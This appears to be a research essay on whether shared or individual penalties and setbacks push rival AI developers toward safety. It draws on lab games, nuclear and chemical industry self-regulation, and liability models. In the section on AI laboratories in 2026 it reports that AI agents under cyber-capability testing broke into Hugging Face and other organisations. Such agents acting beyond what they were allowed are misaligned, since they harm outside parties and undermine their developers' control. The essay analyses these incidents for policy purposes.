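Groups gained by reaching the target only when the risk of loss was 90%, so failing at 10% was sensible and failing at 50% cost nothing on average. At 90%, the game is a stag hunt. If the other five players have each paid €20, the sixth keeps €20 by paying the same and expects only €4 by paying nothing. If nobody else pays, one person can't reach the target and does better to keep the money. Half of the groups at 90% succeeded, and the others fell only a little short.

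A shared loss can therefore make people pay for safety, even though nobody punishes those who don't, when they believe their own payment may decide whether the loss happens. Players don't believe this when they race against a rival who will be unsafe regardless.

A group can succeed even when its members' payments are unfair. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version and compared it with groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer members paid a disproportionate share of the cost.

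### Being decisive in a larger group

Santos and Pacheco developed a theory of these games in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (2011). Each of N players either contributes a fraction c of its money or contributes nothing. If fewer than M contribute, everyone loses what they have left with probability r. One player's contribution prevents the loss only if exactly M − 1 of the others contribute, since with fewer the target is out of reach and with more the group has already met it. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when

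(chance that exactly M − 1 others contribute) × r > c.

Suppose that a contribution costs 10% of a player's money and that half the group must contribute. In a group of six, the chance that a player's contribution is decisive is never above 35%, however common contributors are in the population. Nobody therefore has a reason to contribute unless the risk of loss is above 29%. This threshold rises to 42% in a group of 12 and 61% in a group of 24. A stricter requirement can lower the threshold. If all six players had to contribute, each would be decisive whenever the other five did, and a risk of just over 10% could be enough.

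Santos and Pacheco conclude that people are most likely to cooperate in small groups that face a high risk and a demanding target. They suggest that several agreements among small groups may achieve more than a single agreement that includes everybody would.

An AI race in which any failure ruins everyone resembles the strictest version, because every developer has to be careful. A developer's precautions then prevent the disaster only if all its rivals are careful too. If each rival is careful with a probability of 80%, all of them will be careful 41% of the time in a race of five and 13% of the time in a race of ten. This is a reason to expect a shared setback to be more effective at restraining a few developers who trust one another than many who do not. The effect runs against Polborn's finding that extra developers make a race safer, which was a result of competition for the prize.

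### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment knew exactly how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) tested players who didn't know the danger point.

Suppose ten countries would each lose 100 in a climate disaster, and each unit of emissions cuts costs the country making it 1. If everyone knows that 100 units of cuts will prevent the disaster and each country has promised 10, a country that cuts one unit too few saves 1 and loses 100. If the necessary amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only half a percentage point, which is worth 0.5 to the country that makes the cut and 5 to the ten countries together. Uncertainty therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which no country cuts anything although all of them would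 be better off if they all did.

The same contrast appeared in the experiment. Groups almost always avoided the disaster when they knew the danger point, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. AI developers don't know how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous, or how much testing is enough, so a shared setback is likely to restrain them less than it restrained the groups in Milinski and colleagues' experiment, even if they agree about how much they would lose.

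Communication can help when players are unsure of each other. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups facing a shared loss did better if their members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even when the groups were culturally mixed. Communication kept willing contributors from giving up when their group fell behind its target, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

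### Private threats and threats from others

Experiments on interdependent security come closer to comparing the two kinds of setback. In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007), players decided whether to invest in security when one player's neglect could also harm the others. When everyone chose at the same time, groups often failed to reach full investment. They did better when players could choose the order in which they moved, which let some invest first and others see that they had.

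Players also invested together more often when each player's own investment would prevent the largest single threat to that player. Kunreuther and Heal's airline example shows why. Each airline would pay up to 180 for screening even if the other did none. If the chance of an unscreened bomb exploding on its own plane were swapped with the chance of it exploding on the other airline's, it would pay only up to 80, because more of the danger would come from the other airline.

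This result supports the view that people take more care over a loss they can prevent than over one that somebody else may cause. But Hess and colleagues varied how much danger a player's own precautions removed, not who bore the loss after a given failure. A group penalty that fell in full on the careless player, and on everyone else as well, would not change the danger that player faced from its own carelessness.

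*Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) compared repeated games in which carelessness always caused a loss with games in which it only made a loss more likely. People cooperated much more when the loss was certain. When it was random, they reacted both to what the other player had done and to whether they had just suffered a loss. An AI developer that skips precautions for years without an accident may likewise conclude that it never needed them. An earlier analysis, *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), found that whether players could learn each other's choices influenced investment even more than randomness did.

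None of these shared-loss games has a prize that a careless player can take from the others. Players in a climate game can also cover another player's missing payment, but one laboratory's extra testing does not make a rival's system safe. Developers in a race would therefore probably succeed less often than the players in these games.

### An experiment that would isolate the setback

Neither of the two race experiments varies who bears the setback. Domingos and Han list the focus on private risk among their study's limitations. Their game would need only a few changes to compare private and shared setbacks, but making the winner's setback ruin both players would not be enough, because the loser of a short race has earned so little that losing it would hardly matter.

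A better version would start every player with 50 units that a setback could take away. All players who had been unsafe would risk a setback, whether or not they won. If only the winner risked one, then under an individual setback a player facing an unsafe rival could cut corners in every round but one, finish just behind and run no risk. The experimenters would vary only whether a setback wiped out the player responsible or both players.

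Participants could first race a computer that they know will be unsafe in every round, so they don't have to guess what their rival will do. The table shows a participant's expected earnings with a 60% cap and nine rounds.

| Who loses after a failure | Always safe | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Only the player that failed | 55 | 47 |
| Both players, when failures are independent | 22 | 19 |
| Both players, when unsafe players fail together | 22 | 47 |

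With an individual setback, a participant earns 8 more by being safe. If a setback hits both players and failures are independent, being safe earns only 3 more. If unsafe players always fail together, the participant's own precautions cannot prevent the disaster, and being unsafe earns 25 more. A clear fall in safe play in the last treatment would be direct evidence for the cancellation effect. If people were equally safe in all three treatments, they would be paying less attention to which losses they can prevent than players in the models do.

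The experimenters should then repeat the treatments with pairs of people. A participant may be reluctant to ruin another person even when doing so would raise their own payoff, and playing against a computer would not show this. Asking participants what they expected their rival to do would help separate this reluctance from trust. The difference between the 10% and 60% caps in Domingos and Han's study was about a third of a standard deviation, and an experiment needs roughly 140 independent participants per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The treatments with pairs would need more, because paired participants influence each other's choices.

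## Comparing industries in which one firm's accident hurt the others

Evidence from real industries is rougher than evidence from experiments, but the firms have far more at stake. An accident at one firm may help its rivals win its customers, but it can also hurt them if customers, investors and regulators lose confidence in the whole industry. The harm can outweigh the gain. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite research showing that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall.

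Losses like these are collective setbacks. Because of the cancellation effect, they give a firm no direct reason to be more careful, but they do give it a reason to care how its rivals behave. Nuclear operators and chemical companies in the United States both responded by setting up organisations to improve safety across their industries, with very different results.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

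In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Electric utilities' shares fell as a group, and Barnett and King noted in 2008 that U.S. regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the industry's response.

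The operators founded INPO in December 1979 to inspect their plants and raise standards. After the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors. The others were on loan from the industry, and those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the utility being inspected. An inspection took five to six weeks, and the team graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

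Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site had a grade of 4 had to explain it on the spot. A grade of 5 meant the site had to shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s. Grades also affected what operators paid for insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight.

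INPO demonstrated its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the response from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. These penalties punished a single company for unsafe conduct, even though no accident had occurred.

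### Why operators paid for inspections of each other

An invented example shows how a shared loss can lead firms to set up a system of individual penalties. Suppose each of 26 utilities has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, and an accident at any of them costs every utility $1 billion. Better procedures would cost a utility $5 million a year and halve its chance of an accident.

A utility that adopted the procedures alone would save 0.05% × 1,000 = 0.5 a year and pay 5, so no utility does this. If all 26 adopt them, each saves 13 and pays 5. Every utility therefore gains from an arrangement that makes them all comply, although each would prefer to be exempt. If an accident hurt only the utility responsible, the same arrangement would save each utility just 0.5, so none would want it.

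The collective setback leaves the reward for a utility's own care at 0.5, but it makes each utility willing to support inspections and penalties. The penalties work only if they lower a careless utility's payoff by at least another 4.5 a year. Higher premiums, embarrassment in front of other chief executives and the threat of dismissal could all contribute.

### What INPO achieved

The National Commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made nuclear power safer. Over 30 years, the industry greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns, and its collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. Rees also considered the industry's self-regulation a success.

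It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. All the operators took part, so there are no similar plants outside the system for comparison. The regulator, the NRC, also changed its approach. After Three Mile Island, it set up a task force to suggest changes to basic plant safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Operators also lose money whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so they had their own reasons to prevent shutdowns. Severe accidents are too rare to show directly whether they became less likely.

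Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. The NRC had placed the plant in its top category shortly before. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems but doesn't publish its grades. In 1985, a review by leaders of the utility industry recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, but the industry refused.

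There is therefore good evidence of how the INPO system put pressure on operators, but weaker evidence of how much safety it added. Nuclear operators were also not in a race. They faced little economic competition, so a utility that took more care did not lose a prize to a faster rival.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies suffered as well. Insurers became reluctant to cover any operation involving chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for those who lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

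In October 1989, the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Every member had to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies had to have but not what results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could do so by using less paper in its offices.

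Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, but nobody from outside had to check those results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Members and non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers used the toxic-release reports that facilities must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

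Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and then improved more slowly. The yearly difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left the programme. They were therefore cautious in claiming that members did worse, but more confident that membership brought no improvement.

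The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it, which could have pushed those companies to become cleaner.

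They attribute the poor results among members to adverse selection, in which the worst performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which companies adopt the codes on paper but avoid the expensive work because nobody checks. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since a failure often harms the whole industry. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. The association also had limited power to solve them, because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors may punish each other.

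The chemical companies were also protecting a shared reputation, which a company can improve without improving its plants. Advertising may win back public trust in an industry, though it can't restore the fish in a shared fishery.

This evidence is better than any for INPO because it compares members with non-members, but it concerns pollution, not accidents. A programme could improve emergency planning without reducing everyday emissions. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, or have already made the easiest improvements. The National Commission cites an analysis that credits the programme with some success because executives of leading firms put pressure on others at industry meetings, but any such pressure had no visible effect on members' emissions.

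### How accidents affected rivals' shares

Barnett and King measured how much one chemical company's accident hurt the others. They searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 and found 92 accidents that injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of 735 firms with chemical operations, they used the usual relationship between its shares and the stock market to predict how the shares would move, then compared the prediction with what happened in the five days after each accident.

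The company responsible lost about 1% of its market value on average. The effect on rivals with a facility in the same line of business changed over time.

| Period | Rival's average loss after an accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

Between the Bhopal disaster and the start of Responsible Care, an ordinary accident therefore cost a rival about as much as it typically cost the company at fault. Investors, at least, had come to treat chemical accidents as a collective setback. The effect then disappeared, and King and Lenox found that during those same years Responsible Care members were improving no faster than other firms.

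Barnett and King attribute this to communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, paid for advertising and helped each other respond to emergencies, which may have persuaded people that an accident at one plant was weak evidence about the others. In support of this, they found that Responsible Care reduced the harm that members' accidents did to other firms, whether or not those firms were members. Membership gave a firm no extra protection from accidents at other firms.

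If this is right, the programme reduced the loss that one company's accident caused the others. Each company still bore the losses from its own accidents, so the programme need not have made anyone less careful. But it may have weakened companies' reason to police their rivals. In the invented example, a utility would no longer pay for inspections once accidents elsewhere no longer hurt it.

The estimates are less certain than a sample of 30,751 pairs of firms and accidents would normally make them. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. The sample also covers only 92 accidents, and the share prices of firms in one industry tend to move together, so the pairs are not independent. Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal over time and found no sign of it. They did not measure how much members communicated, so their explanation remains an inference.

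Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Barnett and King mention reports that the association also began to discipline some members. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King found that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside inspectors.

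### Oil companies after their own accidents and others'

The oil industry shows how learning from one's own accident differs from learning from somebody else's. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims. It introduced a company-wide safety system in 1992 and later reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009.

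The accident hurt other companies too. An Amoco executive complained that the public had "painted" his company "with the same brush". But the National Commission found that the industry made too little effort to apply the lessons to offshore drilling, and that companies soon forgot their promises to fund research on spill response. Exxon's account of its own improvement is not independent evidence, but the contrast between Exxon and the rest of the industry fits the models, in which a firm responds to losses that its own precautions can prevent.

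After the 2010 spill, the National Commission recommended that oil companies create a body similar to INPO. It expected this to be harder than in nuclear power, because the oil industry is more fragmented, uses more varied technology and has more commercial secrets to protect. It also warned against relying on such a body without a strong regulator. In 2004, US regulators left large investment banks to assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulators abandoned it as a failure during the 2008 financial crisis.

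### AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents whose cyber abilities OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

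The agents directly harmed the organisations they broke into, not the developers' main competitors. The developers then paused some of their own work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stated in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after further incidents involving its agents. It also faced its own Senate investigation over the break-in.

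These were individual setbacks, most of which the developers imposed on themselves. They don't show that a developer becomes more careful when a rival has an accident, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each had incidents of their own. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

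The clearest candidate for a collective setback is an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so that disclosure cannot have started it (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*). The laboratories must spend time and pay legal fees to respond to an inquiry, but it is not yet a penalty.

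The industry's other shared response was a set of promises. In September, Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It applies to companies that had no known part in the break-in, but its timing alone does not show that the break-in led to it, because many other events and pressures also came before it.

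### Few firms, visible conduct and power to punish

The cases differ in three conditions that affect whether firms can turn a shared loss into safer behaviour.

| Industry | Few firms? | Visible conduct? | Power to exclude or punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after 1979 | Yes, 26 utilities by 2010 | Yes to other operators, through regular inspections, but not to the public | Yes, through the regulator, the insurer and pressure from other executives |
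| Chemicals in the 1990s | No, about 1,500 firms, most of them outside the programme | Partly, through public emissions reports, but nobody checked compliance with the codes | Very little, since the association could expel members but had not done so |
| AI in October 2026 | Yes among the leading US developers, but the accord leaves out developers elsewhere | Partly, through companies' own disclosures and promised outside reviews | None under the accord |

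King and Lenox also point to these differences when they contrast Responsible Care with INPO. They argue that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who can see what firms do and have no stake in the result. Nuclear power had all three conditions, along with weak competition, so we cannot tell from the comparison which mattered most.

The chemical industry's history hints that firms can become safer when their conduct is visible, even without penalties from a trade association. From 1987, companies had to report their toxic releases, and emissions fell at firms that had never joined Responsible Care. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Unsafe work by AI developers is harder to observe. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded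 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even if outside evaluators shorten such delays, the accord's other signatories will still have no agreed way to punish a company for what the evaluators find.

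## Choosing a penalty for one developer or for all

A penalty gives a developer a direct reason to be safe only if being safe lowers the penalty it expects. Penalizing its rivals too can help by giving them a reason to stop it from acting unsafely. A regulator choosing between an individual and a shared penalty can work through four questions.

1. Can anyone show whose work caused the failure? If so, the simplest penalty is a charge on that developer alone.
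2. Can that developer pay? If not, the regulator can require insurance, hold money in advance, or penalise unsafe work before it causes an accident.
3. Can rivals see and influence each other's safety work? If they can't, charging all of them gives them a reason to police each other but no means of doing it.
4. How much less would a developer expect to pay if it alone became safe? The saving has to exceed what it gains by cutting corners, both when its rivals are safe and when they are not.

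### Five penalties for the same accident

Suppose four developers can each gain 6 by cutting corners. An unsafe developer has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 200 in damage to the public, and a safe one never does. Accidents are independent, and each developer has 50 available to pay claims. Cutting corners costs the public an average of 20 per developer, far more than the developer gains.

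Under individual liability, the developer at fault owes 200 but can pay only 50. A shortcut therefore adds 5 to its expected payments, less than the 6 it gains, so the developer cuts corners. If harm results, the victims go without 150 of what they are owed. A developer that could pay in full would expect to lose 20 and would choose to be safe. But if victims could prove who was responsible only a quarter of the time, its expected loss would fall to 5.

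Compulsory insurance ensures that victims are paid, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell safe developers from unsafe ones. An insurer that inspects each developer can charge an unsafe one 20 more than a safe one, which is enough to deter the shortcut. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both the same premium, so a shortcut costs the developer nothing, and developers have less reason to be careful than they had without insurance. The insurer could make the developer pay the first part of each claim, but that part would have to exceed 60 to deter the shortcut, which is more than the developer has.

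Joint liability lets victims collect from the other developers whatever the one at fault cannot pay. Courts usually apply it to parties who each contributed to the same harm, so extending it to careful competitors would need a new rule. Under such a rule, each of the four would pay 50 and the victims would recover everything. The developer at fault would still lose only 50, so the rule would give it no more reason to be safe.

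American nuclear operators pool part of their liability in a similar way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and extended in 2024 to the end of 2065, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator pays an extra premium afterwards of up to about $158 million per reactor. These premiums, which operators have never had to pay, could raise about another $15 billion from the roughly 95 reactors.

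The retrospective premium divides the cost of an accident above the first layer of insurance among the reactors in the pool. If that excess were $9.5 billion, each reactor's share would be $100 million. If an operator with one reactor lowered its yearly chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would save $100,000 a year in expected premiums, while the pool as a whole would save $9.5 million. The operator's main financial reason to prevent the accident is therefore to avoid losing its own plant.

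Finally, a regulator could make the whole industry pause after any accident. Suppose a pause costs each developer 70 in lost income, and several accidents in the same period still cause only one pause. A developer with safe rivals expects to lose 7 by cutting corners, so it stays safe. If all three rivals are unsafe, they have a 27% chance of triggering the pause anyway, so its own shortcut adds only 5.1 to its expected loss and it cuts corners too. A pause doesn't depend on collecting money from a company that may be bankrupt, but it also stops useful work. It may not deter a developer that is far behind, which has less income to lose and might use the time to catch up.

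The table compares the five penalties. For the retrospective premium, it assumes that ordinary fixed-price insurance covers the first 40 of each accident's losses and that the developers divide the rest.

| Penalty | Who pays after an accident | Added cost of a shortcut, rivals all safe | Added cost of a shortcut, rivals all unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | The developer at fault, up to 50 | 5 | 5 |
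| Compulsory insurance with inspections | The insurer | 20 | 20 |
| Compulsory insurance without inspections | The insurer | 0 | 0 |
| Joint liability | All four developers, 50 each | 5 | 3.6 |
| Retrospective premium | The insurer pays 40, then all four pay 40 each | 4 | 3.2 |
| Industry-wide pause | All four developers, through lost income | 7 | 5.1 |

Only insurance with inspections costs a developer more in both situations than the 6 it gains. Joint liability and the retrospective premium become weaker when rivals are unsafe, because a rival's accident may already have used up the developer's money.

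In a race for a large prize, penalties that follow an accident are even weaker. When the setback probability is 20%, Alder gains 47 by being unsafe against an unsafe Birch. A fine after a failure would have to exceed 235 to cancel that gain. The prize and the market together are worth only 130, and the failure would already have wiped out Alder's earnings. If inspectors always caught unsafe work, a fine of just over 47 for the work itself would be enough, and the regulator could collect it before any accident.

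### Why each member must face the whole loss

A regulator that can't tell who caused a loss might divide it among the whole group. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows why this fails when members act separately. It models a team in which anyone can measure the total output but nobody can see how hard each person worked.

Suppose each of four workers can add 30 to the team's output by making an effort that costs the worker 20. All four efforts are worthwhile, but if the team divides its output equally, a worker who makes the effort receives only 7.5 of the extra 30, so nobody makes it.

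No other way of dividing the output solves this problem, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. At the most efficient level of effort, the last bit of work adds exactly as much to output as it costs the worker. A worker will choose that level only if their pay rises by the full amount they add. But if the team divides an extra unit of output among its members, their raises must add up to one unit, so they can't each receive a full unit.

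That argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, but a longer argument covers bonuses and sudden cuts. If output falls by 30, the team knows that somebody shirked but not who. To deter every worker, it must cut everyone's pay by at least 20. Those cuts total at least 80, but the team has only 30 less to distribute.

A group penalty works if the team doesn't have to distribute everything it produces. Each worker could receive 30 if output reaches 120 and nothing otherwise. A worker who shirks then saves 20 but loses 30. If one worker shirks, the remaining output of 90 has to go to somebody outside the team. Holmström gives this as a reason for a firm to have an owner who is not one of the workers. A regulator that collects fines can also be this outsider, though it should not depend on the money, since it would then profit from failures.

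Holmström's solution assumes that people care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that this solution doesn't always work for people who dislike risk. A team of such people may do better with what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. The member who escapes can receive the money taken from the others, so the team still distributes all its output. Among rival developers, however, paying the one who escapes could give each a reason to hope that another fails.

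As Karp notes, Segerson's charge for total pollution, which appeared in a journal in 1988, draws on Holmström's analysis. If x is the measured pollution and x<sub>0</sub> the target, each farm pays

t(x − x<sub>0</sub>) + k when pollution is above the target, and t(x − x<sub>0</sub>) when it is below.

Here t is the rate per unit of pollution and k is the fixed penalty for missing the target. The second amount is negative, so it is a subsidy.

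Suppose there are three farms, each unit of pollution does 9 of damage, and one farm can prevent a unit at a cost of 6. If t is 9 for every farm and there is no fixed penalty, that farm saves 9 by spending 6, so it prevents the unit. If the three farms split the charge and pay 3 each, it would save only 3, so it lets the pollution continue. The full charge works because the farm's saving equals the damage it prevents, even though the three farms together pay 27 for a unit that does 9 of damage.

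When pollution is below the target, the same rate would pay the three farms a total of 27 for each further unit prevented. Segerson shows that combining the per-unit charge with a fixed penalty can avoid this overpayment. If the per-unit rate t is 3, the three subsidies add up to 9, the value of the cleaner water. The fixed penalty then has to supply the other 6 of each farm's incentive. A penalty of 300 does this if preventing one unit lowers the chance of missing the target by 2 percentage points, since 2% of 300 is 6.

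The regulator only has to measure the pollution in the water, and each farm can choose the cheapest way to reduce it. But to set the charges, the regulator needs to know how much each farm's precautions affect the total. Segerson expected this to require a separate model of how water drains from each farm. For AI, the regulator would need to know how much each developer's testing affects the chance of an accident, which is much harder to estimate. Pollution can also be measured every month, whereas a serious AI accident might happen once or never, so a regulator would probably have to base the charge on something more frequent, such as near misses.

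Laboratory evidence supports the basic incentive. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) tested two taxes based on the harm from total pollution. When participants could not communicate, both taxes brought emissions close to the best level for society.

### What a developer would pay to stop a rival

Holmström's workers can't see or correct each other. If developers can do both, a group penalty gives them a reason to. Under individual liability, a safe developer in the group of four loses nothing from a rival's shortcut, so it would pay nothing to stop it. Under joint liability, it expects to lose 10% × 50 = 5, so it would pay up to 5 to stop the shortcut.

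The three safe developers together would pay up to 15. The fourth gains 6 from its shortcut and expects to lose 5 from its own accidents, a net gain of only 1. The others could persuade it to be safe by offering slightly more than 1, or by threatening to withhold something it values at more than 1, such as shared test data.

Even the retrospective premium, which divides the loss, could work this way. The unsafe developer comes out ahead by 2, while the other three expect to lose 12. A divided charge is too weak to deter developers who act separately, but it can deter a group that can bargain or enforce an agreement, because the group still bears most of the loss.

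The developers might still fail to organise. If an inspection that would prevent the shortcut costs 8, no developer will pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. This is a second-order free-rider problem, in which people avoid the work of making others safe rather than the work of being safe themselves. *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989) found that cooperation in policing others is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the original task.

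Hypocrisy can therefore be useful. If two developers are unsafe under joint liability, each loses a net 1.5 by becoming safe itself but saves 4.5 by making the other safe. Each would therefore gain by contributing up to 4.5 towards an inspection of its rival while staying unsafe itself. If enough developers do this, all of them may end up being inspected. Heckathorn suggests that hypocrisy may be important while a group is learning to cooperate.

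Policing requires being able to find out who is careless and to change what they do. *Collective sanctions* (Levinson, 2003) treats these abilities as separate advantages that a group may have over an outside authority. It counts joint liability and insurance among the modern counterparts of older collective punishments. Competing AI laboratories know more about each other's technology than most regulators do, but they keep much of their work secret and have little authority over one another.

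Peer policing is a weaker argument for group penalties in a race than among firms that don't compete, because racing developers already have a reason to stop each other from being unsafe. If Alder is safe, its payoff falls from 60 to 5 when Birch becomes unsafe, even if the setback is individual, so stopping Birch is already worth up to 55 to Alder. With a setback probability of 20%, a fully collective setback raises this only to 56. Nuclear utilities had no prize to lose, so almost all of their motive to police each other came from the shared loss.

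Competition also makes developers unreliable inspectors of each other. An unsafe Alder would gain 44 if Birch alone became safe, so it might exaggerate Birch's failings while hiding its own. Developers might therefore do better to pay for independent inspectors.

### Objections to charging everyone

A group penalty can encourage concealment. If any accident triggers a pause that sets each developer back by 70, the developer responsible and every rival that learns of the accident will want to keep it quiet. Under individual liability, a rival has no such reason to hide the accident and may benefit from exposing it. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* found in computer experiments that rewards for helping a group can lead its members to enforce norms that work against the common good. A norm against reporting accidents would be an example.

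An extra penalty for concealment can help if discovery is likely. If a hidden accident has a 50% chance of being discovered, the extra penalty must exceed 70 to make disclosure worthwhile. At a 20% chance, it must exceed 280, which is more than any of the four developers could pay. A regulator could instead exempt accidents that developers report promptly, at least when they cause little harm, and use outside evaluators to find unreported ones.

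Group penalties also punish careful developers. Under joint liability, a safe developer with three unsafe rivals expects to pay 13.6 and might leave the industry. Segerson had a similar worry that heavy charges would drive farmers out of farming. A regulator could give every developer a fixed refund, which wouldn't change a developer's incentive as long as the amount didn't depend on its own behaviour.

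Another answer is to exempt developers that pass an independent inspection. With three unsafe rivals, an unsafe developer expects to lose 17.2 under joint liability. Becoming safe would save it all of that with the exemption, but only 3.6 without it. However, exempt developers lose nothing when a rival fails, so they no longer have a reason to police their rivals. And if inspectors can reliably identify unsafe work, the regulator could penalise only the developers responsible for it.

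Collusion is a further danger. In the experiment by Suter and colleagues, emissions fell well below the best level when participants could communicate. The three-farm example suggests a reason. Farms that act together save 27 by preventing one unit of pollution, so they will spend 20 to prevent 9 of damage. Scaling the tax down restored the efficient result in the experiment. In the example, the right charge is 3 per farm if the farms cooperate and 9 if they don't, so the regulator has to know whether they cooperate. AI developers that cooperated under a group penalty might likewise hold back useful products, and they could also use their meetings to fix prices.

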